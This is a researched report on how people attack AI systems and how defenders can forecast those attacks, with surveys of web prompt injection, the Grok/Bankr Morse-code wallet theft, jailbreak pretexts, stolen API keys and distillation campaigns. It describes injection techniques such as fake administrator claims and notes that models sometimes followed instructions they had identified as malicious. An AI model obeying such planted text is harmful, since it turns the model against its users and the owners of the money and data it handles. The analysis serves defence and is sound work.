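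Nobody has confirmed that the attack worked, though some press reports have treated it as a success. It isn't clear which platform's reviewer, if any, read the page. Trying so many methods may have made the page easier to catch. Honest advertisers have no reason to include invisible approvals, and a platform could look for them by comparing the text in the code with the text on the screen. Lin recommends a similar check for academic papers.

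### Three surveys of the web

Individual cases can't show which aims are common. Three surveys have tried to find out, each with a different method.

#### A count of 1.2 billion addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched part of the October 2025 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The part they searched covered 1.2 billion web addresses. They also used results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

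The search produced 31,206 matches. About half were harmless, such as tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. After checking the matches, the researchers kept around 15,400 instructions on 11,700 pages. Only about eight in every million addresses in the Common Crawl data contained an instruction.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends before the page itself. The invisible share rises to 87% if text concealed by its colour, size or position is included. Website operators wrote 78% of the instructions, and most of the rest came from people who post on other companies' sites, for example in job listings.

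Counting instructions can exaggerate how many people are involved. In this collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and a single instruction to repeat a fixed text forever appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts (websites or servers). The owners of those hosts probably didn't all decide independently to use it, since they may have copied the same advice or installed the same software.

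The researchers grouped the instructions by objective. An instruction could belong to more than one group, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Objective | Instructions | Share of instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
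| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Extract secret information | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Many of the people who hid instructions to make an AI system produce nonsense were probably trying to stop it from copying their pages. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but of the 2,042 hosts in total, 1,864 carried instructions meant to disrupt AI systems and 1,795 carried instructions meant to protect data, so at least 1,617 carried both.

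Of the pages for which the researchers found an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. This shows that the instructions tend to stay in place, but not that they are becoming more common, because the researchers checked the history only of pages that still had them in October 2025.

#### Do the instructions work?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different instructions from their collection. They gave the page containing each one to 13 language models in four formats and asked for a summary, making 5,200 trials in all. A person then checked whether the model had followed the hidden instruction. By my count from the published results, the model did so in 81 trials, or about 1.6%.

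Models obeyed the hidden instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its code, and 0.2% when they received the full server response. Small models given plain text obeyed most often, at 8%. The code and the server response preserve clues that someone has hidden the text, but they caused errors in 20% and 26% of trials respectively, mainly because they were too long for some models. Some of the apparent resistance is therefore a failure to produce a summary.

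In 800 trials, commercial models with unpublished internals followed the injected instruction five times and explicitly pointed it out about a quarter of the time. But in six trials across all the models tested, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

The experiment measured summaries, not purchases or deletions, and an agent with tools might be more or less vulnerable. It also used instructions that people had left on the web, most of them crude, so their low success rate doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve. It does suggest that most of the people who wrote them either hadn't tested them carefully or didn't much care whether they worked.

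#### A security company's detections

Unit 42 analysed injections that its parent company's systems had detected. The most common intent was to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe in place of a summary (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%). Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages are based on, and the detections aren't a random sample of the web.

The report puts the third most common intent, getting past AI moderation, at 9.5% in its text but 5.5% in its chart. The text is probably right, because at 5.5% moderation bypass would rank below search manipulation and restricting AI access, which the chart puts at 8.1% each. The shares in the chart also add up to only 95.5%, and replacing 5.5% with 9.5% brings the total to 99.5%.

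In 85.2% of cases, the wording relied on what Unit 42 calls social engineering, such as claiming to be an administrator or to be running an authorised test. People have long told each other these lies, and writing them requires no knowledge of how a model works. Unit 42 found 22 distinct techniques, some of them more elaborate, but most of the pages contained a single instruction.

Unit 42 rates an instruction's severity by the action requested, partly because defenders rarely see which attacks succeed. A request to delete a database is therefore "critical", whoever makes it. One example is a short website comment with no sign of its intended target. Another combines destructive commands with a demand to stop scraping the site (collecting its content automatically). The label "data destruction" accurately describes both requests, but the second author seems to have wanted to keep scrapers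 away.

#### Google's comparison over time

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) also used Common Crawl, which archives two to three billion pages each month. Google searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match was suspicious in context, and had people check the results. Google found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and some attempts to steal data or destroy files.

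Google doesn't say how common each type was. It describes the malicious attempts as unsophisticated and mostly the work of individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It found no significant use of the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. This is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, because Common Crawl's monthly archives vary in size and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. Google labels only theft and destruction as malicious, so the figure appears to exclude search manipulation, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* counts that as malicious. If the figure does exclude it, the 32% is mainly a rise in crude attempts that Google thinks are unlikely to succeed, and is weak evidence about marketers or scammers.

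Google expects more serious attacks soon because prompt injection is becoming easier and more rewarding for attackers. It used to be difficult, and AI systems often failed to complete harmful actions even when they attempted them. AI systems can now do more, and attackers can use agents to automate their own work. These changes seem a better reason to expect growth than a three-month trend. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals have begun to develop tools for these attacks.

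### Old goals, new goals and no malice

I roughly divide the aims found in the three surveys into old and new. Promotion, fraud and theft are old, and an aim is new if nobody could have had it before language models existed. I count pranks and attempts to keep scrapers out as non-malicious, even when their wording is aggressive.

| Survey | Old goals | New goals | No malicious goal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
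| Khodayari and colleagues | About 10% | Under 0.1% | At least 27% | Most disruption and general overrides |
| Unit 42 | About 24% | No figure | About 37% | About 39% |
| Google | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

In Khodayari and colleagues' data, the old goals are mostly reputation manipulation. The non-malicious share includes data protection and bot identification, and could be as high as 47% if no instruction had both purposes. Including the disruptive instructions that were really aimed at scrapers would raise it further. In Unit 42's data, the old goals are moderation bypass, search manipulation and unauthorised payments, while irrelevant output and access restriction count as non-malicious. I classed data destruction and Unit 42's "others" category as unclear.

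Microsoft's 50 prompts and Lin's 18 papers don't belong in the table. All of them served old goals, but the researchers were looking for hidden instructions meant to promote something or win favourable reviews, so they were very unlikely to find new goals.

The gap between 10% and 24% probably reflects how the researchers found their pages. A security company looks for threats, while Common Crawl includes many hobbyists and small sites. Neither percentage estimates how much harm people are doing. Google and Khodayari et al. drew on the same archive, so their agreement that most injections are crude is weaker evidence than if they had used independent samples.

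New goals are nearly absent. The clearest example of one is making a system reveal its system prompt, which Khodayari and colleagues found nine times. Even this may be a means to another goal, since Unit 42 points out that a leaked system prompt can help an attacker write a jailbreak. Keeping scrapers away is an older goal. Site owners have long used a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay out of certain pages, and some now try sabotage because AI companies' scrapers don't always comply.

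### From attempts to proven losses

Of the established kinds of crime, payment fraud could benefit most from agents with access to money. Unit 42 found pages with instructions for agents to buy running shoes, subscribe to a service, make a donation or send $5,000. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found similar pages, including one with complete instructions for a PayPal transfer. Unit 42 and Forcepoint may have seen some of the same pages, since both describe a donation link placed in a page's metadata. Neither Unit 42's report nor Help Net Security's article identifies an agent that paid.

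The clearest proven loss came in May 2026, through a social media post. Bankr is a service that trades cryptocurrency on instructions written in ordinary language. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, including the account of Grok, xAI's assistant. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, the attacker noticed that Grok's wallet held a membership token that unlocked wider transfer rights. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker had reportedly sent the token there.

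The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it for Bankr's bot. Grok's public reply contained an order to transfer three billion DRB tokens, and the bot carried it out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts the tokens' value at $155,000 to $200,000. A Bankr developer said 80% of the funds had come back and the rest was still under discussion. The attacker may keep the remainder as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

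Bankr had blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but had not carried the block over to the latest version. The theft therefore depended less on a clever prompt than on Bankr letting Grok's public replies trigger transfers of money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classifies the theft as an incident with realised harm. The accounts of the theft aren't fully independent, since The Insider relies on CryptoSlate and the OECD entry has an AI-generated summary.

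On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 more wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) quotes the founder of SlowMist, a blockchain security company, who suspected that the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr's bot. But one victim's report suggests that the attacker got the private keys, the secret codes that control the wallets, another way. The second theft shows that thieves wanted these wallets, but it shouldn't count as a prompt injection unless investigators establish that the attacker used one.

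## What do people try when they want forbidden output or a copy of the model?

The medicine seller only wants to get past the AI reviewer. Other people want something a model can make, such as a sexual image of a celebrity or working malware, and some want the model's abilities for themselves. If the developer forbids what they want, they can try a jailbreak, use someone else's account, switch to a model with fewer restrictions, or ask only for the parts of the job that look harmless.

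### Sexual images of real people

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to make illicit content. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows which account to charge. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that these people had scraped the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten people in December 2024 and later named four of them, who live in Iran, England, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

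Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and describes it as a network of creators, providers and end users. Some members resold access to the AI services, along with detailed instructions for making harmful images. Microsoft alleges that six people built the tools and another ten used them, and that the network made thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit.

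A stolen key hides the user's identity and sends the bill to someone else, but the service's content filters still apply. The network therefore needed a way past the filters, and Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* notes that the complaint also alleges "technical circumvention measures". Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its court filings to keep them from spreading further, so the filings don't show how sophisticated the circumvention was or how much it depended on the wording of prompts.

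Someone who wants such an image needs the victim to be recognisable, but doesn't need a particular model to make it. An open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, can run on the user's own computer, where no provider can refuse a request, record it or close the account. A person with suitable hardware and some skill therefore needs neither a stolen key nor a jailbreak. Storm-2139's customers may have lacked the hardware or the skill, or preferred the pictures from Microsoft's service. The case is good evidence of demand for these images but poor evidence of how most people make them, because Microsoft has no record of what people do on their own computers.

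### Fraud and malware

Fraudsters often ask for ordinary writing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes a scam operation, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent personas. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and also used an automated chatbot. Honest businesses translate messages and run chatbots too, so a scammer rarely needs a jailbreak unless a prompt reveals the scam.

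Malware authors are more likely to be refused. After ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, some Russian-language operators asked for coding help one step at a time. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes malware called HONESTCUE that, while running, sends prompts to Google's Gemini model. Gemini returns code that downloads and starts a second program. Google considers such a prompt unlikely to look malicious without context, and legitimate software also downloads and starts programs.

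Other attackers give a false reason for their request. APT31, a hacking group based in China, posed as a security researcher and asked Gemini to analyse possible attacks on specific US targets. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another group that used a similar pretext to look for flaws in routers and other devices. Real security researchers make the same requests, so a model that refused them all would be less useful to defenders. Platforms face the same difficulty with coded spelling.

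Google doesn't say how often pretexts work, but they can fail. A third group used Gemini several days a week, and Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things that Google's policies forbid.

Researchers have also built algorithms that repeatedly alter a prompt until a model complies. Neither Google report describes an attacker using one. Developers can read the prompts people send them, and many automatically generated jailbreaks look like gibberish, so this absence is slightly stronger evidence of what attackers do than the lack of known gradient attacks in phishing. But some algorithms produce fluent text, and an attacker could run the search on an open-weight model and send Gemini only the finished prompt.

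*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a Russian espionage operation that automated its search for malware that security products would miss. Its AI agents tested the malware against security products, then modified and rebuilt it until none flagged it. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic doesn't establish whether the security products used machine learning or only looked for known patterns, so this may not have been an attack on an AI system. Still, the attackers automated the cycle of rejection and revision that most phishers seemed to work through by hand.

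Based on the return formula, we would expect a spy agency to put in this much effort. But Anthropic also found criminals and a lone activist running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If an agent can do the rebuilding, the work of setting up such methods may no longer keep ordinary criminals from using them.

### What developers see, and what they publish

Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel ones, so a forecaster can't use the report to estimate how common automated malware development is.

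A larger collection has a different bias, because it includes only people Anthropic caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware and other offensive tools. Malware may be easier to recognise than a phishing email that resembles normal business, and someone who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces may escape detection.

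Google says it disrupted some of the campaigns in its February report because the attackers had made security mistakes, which suggests that the report misses more careful groups. Google also can't read prompts sent to other companies. In May 2026 it reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, but it inferred from the code's tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score that they had used some model. If they had removed these clues, Google might have had no reason to suspect AI.

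The companies also have reputations to protect. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. That fits the idea of forecasting from existing goals, but OpenAI has an interest in playing down what its models add. Anthropic has an interest in playing it up, since alarming accounts of misuse also advertise how capable its models are. The two companies may both be right, because attackers can keep their old goals while becoming much better at pursuing them, and Anthropic was writing almost a year later.

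### Influence campaigns

Google found that people running influence campaigns from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia used Gemini for routine office work, such as researching topics, writing articles and adapting material for other languages. As of May 2026, Google had not identified this text in public and had seen no breakthrough in the campaigns' capabilities.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign whose operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and code that would log in to several social networks automatically. They posed as US-based people and Chinese immigrants and encouraged an influencer to criticise the United States. They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to stay hidden. Such reports are unusually good evidence of an attacker's goal because the operators wrote them to explain what they were doing.

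An operator who states the goal too early may get a refusal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

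A refusal matters less if the operator can use another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a Chinese influence operator's work involved more than one AI model. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same name describes a probably Russian operation that had returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

Attackers may use an open-weight model instead of jailbreaking a commercial one. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* summarises a Google report from November 2025 on malware that uses models such as Gemini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder. An open-weight model is probably good enough to translate a scam or write a political post, so few people are likely to work hard on a jailbreak for those purposes. Finding an unknown software flaw is more demanding,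 so attackers may put more effort into getting help from the best commercial models.

### Stolen and resold access

Criminals seem to value commercial models. The seller of Xanthorox, an underground toolkit, advertised it as a custom AI that customers could host themselves and use to write malware and phishing messages. Google found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and concluded that attackers struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones.

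Developers charge for their models, ban accounts and exclude some countries, which creates a market for access. Google saw one China-linked group try to use a public script that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them. Another group used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If one pooled account is banned, the attacker can continue with the rest.

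Others steal access from people who pay for it. Anthropic investigated criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. These criminals stole AI API keys from the victims of their break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they compromised. An attack made with a stolen key can therefore appear to come from the key's owner.

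*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that average underground prices for AI credentials more than doubled during 2026. Some password-stealing malware now also searches for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys. In one intrusion, an attacker got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics processors. The higher prices could reflect greater demand, or developers may have become better at closing stolen accounts, making working ones scarce. It's hard to tell which without sales figures.

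An attacker who steals a key doesn't need the model to make a mistake, because the model works normally for whoever has the key. A developer who tested only how the model responds to hostile prompts would miss this attack. Looking for leaked keys and sudden changes in spending would do more to stop it.

### A rival that wants a cheaper model

A company that wants to catch up with a leading AI developer can train its own model on the leader's outputs. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation by a rival without permission is a form of model extraction.

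In its February report, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before users see it. The prompts covered many tasks in languages other than English. Google recognised the campaign in real time and says it protected the reasoning. It attributed extraction attempts to companies and researchers around the world, and had not seen the state-backed hacking groups it tracks attack leading models directly.

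Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics | Synchronised accounts, shared payment methods, request data that led to specific researchers |
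| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents | Request and infrastructure data, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The prompts were detectable because tens of thousands of similar ones came from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Many would have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

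Researchers who study attacks on models often try to use as few queries as possible, but these companies apparently found it easier to get more accounts than to use fewer queries. They also mostly wanted good answers, so a model that never made a mistake would have been an even better target.

The reported numbers grew in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and, in one ten-day period, forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests. It then allegedly presented the answers, mostly Claude's, as its own and used the exchanges for training. A forecaster who assumed that Moonshot wanted only a copy would have missed the quicker option of using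 Claude to answer its customers. Google, according to Mitchell, now regularly sees distillation campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts. That is a thousand times the size of the campaign Google described in February, but two selected cases don't give a growth rate.

#### How strong is the case against these companies?

Anthropic reports several kinds of technical evidence and says other companies confirmed some of it, but outsiders can't check the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February announcement to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

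The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic originally accused, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory contains at least one error, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The error is a reason to be cautious about the details, though it doesn't show that the broader accusation is false.

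Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the claims. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Counts of exchanges don't measure that role either, because they don't show how much the resulting models improved.

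#### Copying without asking the model

A rival may be able to get training data without querying the model it wants to copy. Tom's Hardware mentions a claim in the South China Morning Post that Thinking Machines, a US developer, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so a developer can run it without fraudulent accounts. This wouldn't work for a company that wants abilities found only in Claude, but that company may be able to buy other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts from data vendors. If those transcripts came from legitimate customers who used Claude normally, Anthropic's checks for coordinated accounts wouldn't flag them.

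## How is such a forecast made, step by step?

A forecaster can get from attackers' goals to dated probabilities in eight steps:

1. List the people who might attack the system and what they want.
2. Mark where the AI system blocks or serves each goal.
3. Work out what an input has to preserve in order to serve the goal.
4. List every route to the goal, including those that ignore the model.
5. Estimate the access, feedback, cost and scale of each route.
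6. Rank the routes and state a probability, with an end date, for each.
7. Test the top routes.
8. Score the forecasts when the period ends, and revise them.

Suppose an online shop that sells household goods uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer whose lamp arrives broken sends a message and a photograph. The agent reads both, looks up the order, and either refunds up to $100 or passes the claim to an employee. Customers don't have to send broken goods back. The shop wants a forecast for January to June 2027. The shop and all its figures are invented.

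### Who wants something from the agent?

The shop's best evidence is its own records from before it had the agent. They show who made false claims, what those people said, and how staff found out. The forecaster then asks what the agent changes for each of those people.

| Who | What they want | What they did before | What the agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Money back for an intact lamp | Told an employee a story | Blocks the goal by asking for a photograph |
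| Organised fraudsters | The same, many times over | Looked for lenient employees | Serves the goal, because a trick that works once may work for everyone |
| Data thief | Other customers' addresses | Phoned staff and posed as a customer | Serves the goal, because the agent can look up orders at any hour |
| Honest customer whom the agent refused | The refund they are owed | Complained to a manager | Blocks the goal, so the customer may retouch a photograph to make a crack clearer |

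The last row is easy to forget because this customer isn't malicious, but a retouched photograph looks the same to the shop whoever sends it.

Evidence from other companies can add people and methods that the shop has never noticed. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of fraudsters' short-term aims and the actions that serve them, built from real incidents. It gives banks' fraud and cybersecurity teams shared names for these aims and actions. The catalogue is only a starting point for the shop, because the first release covers fraud as banks see it and every incident must involve some digital technique. A customer who posts back a box of stones may fall outside it. The catalogue also doesn't show how many of the shop's own customers do these things.

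### What does a false claim have to preserve?

The photograph has to show the right kind of lamp with visible damage. The customer has no original to preserve and can take, borrow or generate any picture that fits, so this is a content-constrained input. If employees check one approved claim in twenty, the picture also has to convince a person who glances at it. Organised fraudsters need many different pictures, since thirty copies of the same cracked lamp would attract attention.

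Some parts of the claim are much harder to fake, because there must be a real order and the money must reach an account the fraudster controls. The shop should therefore check orders and payments as well as pictures, just as a platform should check a seller's contact details.

### Listing the routes

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, popularised the method in 1999. A branch may offer alternatives, any one of which is enough, or list conditions that the attacker must meet together. For the dishonest customer, the tree looks like this:

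- Get a refund and keep an intact lamp
  - Deceive the agent
    - Send a doctored, reused or generated photograph
    - Hide instructions to the agent in the message or photograph
    - Use an optimised attack to change the photograph's pixels
  - Go round the agent
    - Ask for an employee and tell the old story
    - Dispute the payment with the bank
  - Collect someone else's refund
    - Take over a customer's account *and* change where refunds go

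If the forecaster puts a cost on each route, they can use the tree to find the cheapest way to reach the goal. When the attacker has alternatives, the forecaster takes the cost of the cheapest one, and when the attacker must meet several conditions, the forecaster adds their costs. Suppose a generated photograph costs $1 of the customer's time, a bank dispute costs $5, and taking over an account costs $10 plus $15 to redirect the refund. The cheapest route is the photograph. If the shop learned to recognise every generated photograph, and no other route cost less than $5, the bank dispute would become the cheapest route, and some of the fraud would move to bank disputes, which the agent never sees.

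The tree is useful mainly because it makes people write down routes that have nothing to do with AI. But it contains only the routes they think of, and the easiest route isn't always the most likely. For example, a customer may avoid disputing a charge with the bank for fear of losing the card.

#### What MITRE ATLAS adds

Forecasters can check a catalogue for attack routes they have missed. The best known for AI is ATLAS, which MITRE maintains with contributors from industry. It sorts attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques for achieving them. MITRE (2026) listed 16 tactics and 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 57 case studies in the same release.

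The most useful part of the catalogue for forecasting is its label for how much evidence there is that people use a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort the catalogue by these levels. The shop could start with the realized techniques and ask which of them would help someone get a refund.

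However, the label doesn't measure frequency, because a single incident is enough to make a technique "realized". *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) accurately describes the content of ATLAS as a mixture of real cases and security teams' demonstrations. CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems, but the first example on its page is a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's own security team. By questioning an internal model that allocated computing resources, the team learned enough to build a copy, then used the copy to find requests that the original would wrongly approve. This is close to what a fraudster would want from the refund agent, but the testers' job was to break the model, and a customer who wants $60 for a lamp has easier options.

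The size of the catalogue doesn't measure attackers' activity either. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The rise since then may partly reflect new attacks, but MITRE also made it easier to submit material and began publishing monthly updates.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios, and for gaps in its coverage of AI agents and of attacks that combine text with images or sound. MITRE has since added a good deal to ATLAS about agents. The reliance on documented attacks is useful to a forecaster because it makes the catalogue a source of evidence, but forecasting attacks that nobody has documented yet requires other sources.

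#### What OWASP's list adds

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers systems with more power than their task requires. This entry should lead the shop to ask why the refund agent can look up every customer's order when it needs only one.

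A developer can go through the list in an afternoon. But its order applies to language-model applications in general, and it has no entry for a customer who sends an old photograph of somebody else's broken lamp. A team that used the list as its forecast would miss the attack the shop has most reason to expect.

### How much access do attackers have?

Each route on the list needs an estimate of what the attacker can reach, what they learn from a failure, what an attempt costs and how far the method can spread. Researchers often assume generous answers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared those assumptions with how companies use AI. They surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems in industry, between April and July 2023, about six much-studied attacks:

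- data poisoning
- backdoors, which train a model to err when it sees a chosen pattern
- evasion
- model stealing, another name for model extraction
- membership inference, which finds out whether a particular record was in the training data
- attribute inference, which works out sensitive properties of the training data

Each of the six attacks would have been possible against some of the systems. But in the most common arrangement, which 32.8% of participants reported, outsiders could only submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. White-box evasion was possible against only 4.1% of participants' systems, and black-box evasion against 34.6%.

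Research and practice differ most in the number of queries. Grosse and colleagues used two earlier surveys of research to find how many queries each published attack needs, then compared that with how many queries participants said they allowed.

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many | Participants who allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
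| None | – | – | 37% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 5% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 16% |
| No answer | – | – | 19% |

Most companies that allowed any queries permitted either very few or an unlimited number, while the attacks in most of the evasion papers needed a number in between. An attack that needs at least 100 queries would have been possible against about 29% of participants' systems. Similarly, in 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of participants took that share of their data from public sources.

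Participants described their own systems, and some may not have known every way to access them. Most worked for companies in Europe or North America, and the survey left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. It also grouped clients with employees instead of with outsiders, so it may understate what a paying customer can do. Grosse and colleagues found no sign that teams with more knowledge of AI security gave outsiders less access. A forecaster therefore can't infer a system's openness from its builders' expertise, and has to ask them how many queries it allows.

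Each query to the refund agent is a claim, which requires an order. Suppose the shop allows three claims per account in six months. An optimised attack that needs 300 queries would take 300 orders from 100 accounts, and the attacker would learn only whether each claim was approved or refused.

| Route | What it needs | What a failure teaches | Effort | How it could spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored, reused or generated photograph | One order | That this picture failed | Minutes | Anyone can copy the idea |
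| Hidden instructions | One order | That this wording failed, and perhaps why if the agent replies | Minutes | As a sentence to paste |
| Optimised pixel changes | An order, and either many queries or a substitute model | Almost nothing | Days of set-up | In a tool that someone sells |

A fraudster could avoid the query limit by developing pixel changes on a substitute model, but changes that fool the substitute might not fool the shop's model. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on how well attacks transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data. Because the changes might still work on its model, the shop has reason to give this attack a low probability but not zero.

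*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much of this step. A system's owner answers questions about what the system does, how easily a chosen attacker could reach it, and how bad each kind of failure would be. The software matches the answers with a list of attacks and with success rates from published research, then ranks the attacks by risk. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and report that its results agreed closely with experts' analysis.

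This would save the shop a lot of reading, and it treats an employee and a customer as different attackers. However, agreement with experts doesn't show that it predicts what attackers later do. The success rates come from research, so they reflect some of the generous assumptions that Grosse and colleagues found. The list also contains only attacks on machine learning, so it leaves out a bank dispute.

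### Where do the probabilities come from?

Defenders of ordinary software can look up forecasts in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given software flaw within the next 30 days. Every day, FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a new score between 0 and 1 for each flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. A company with 5,000 unpatched flaws can then start by fixing the ones that attackers are most likely to exploit.

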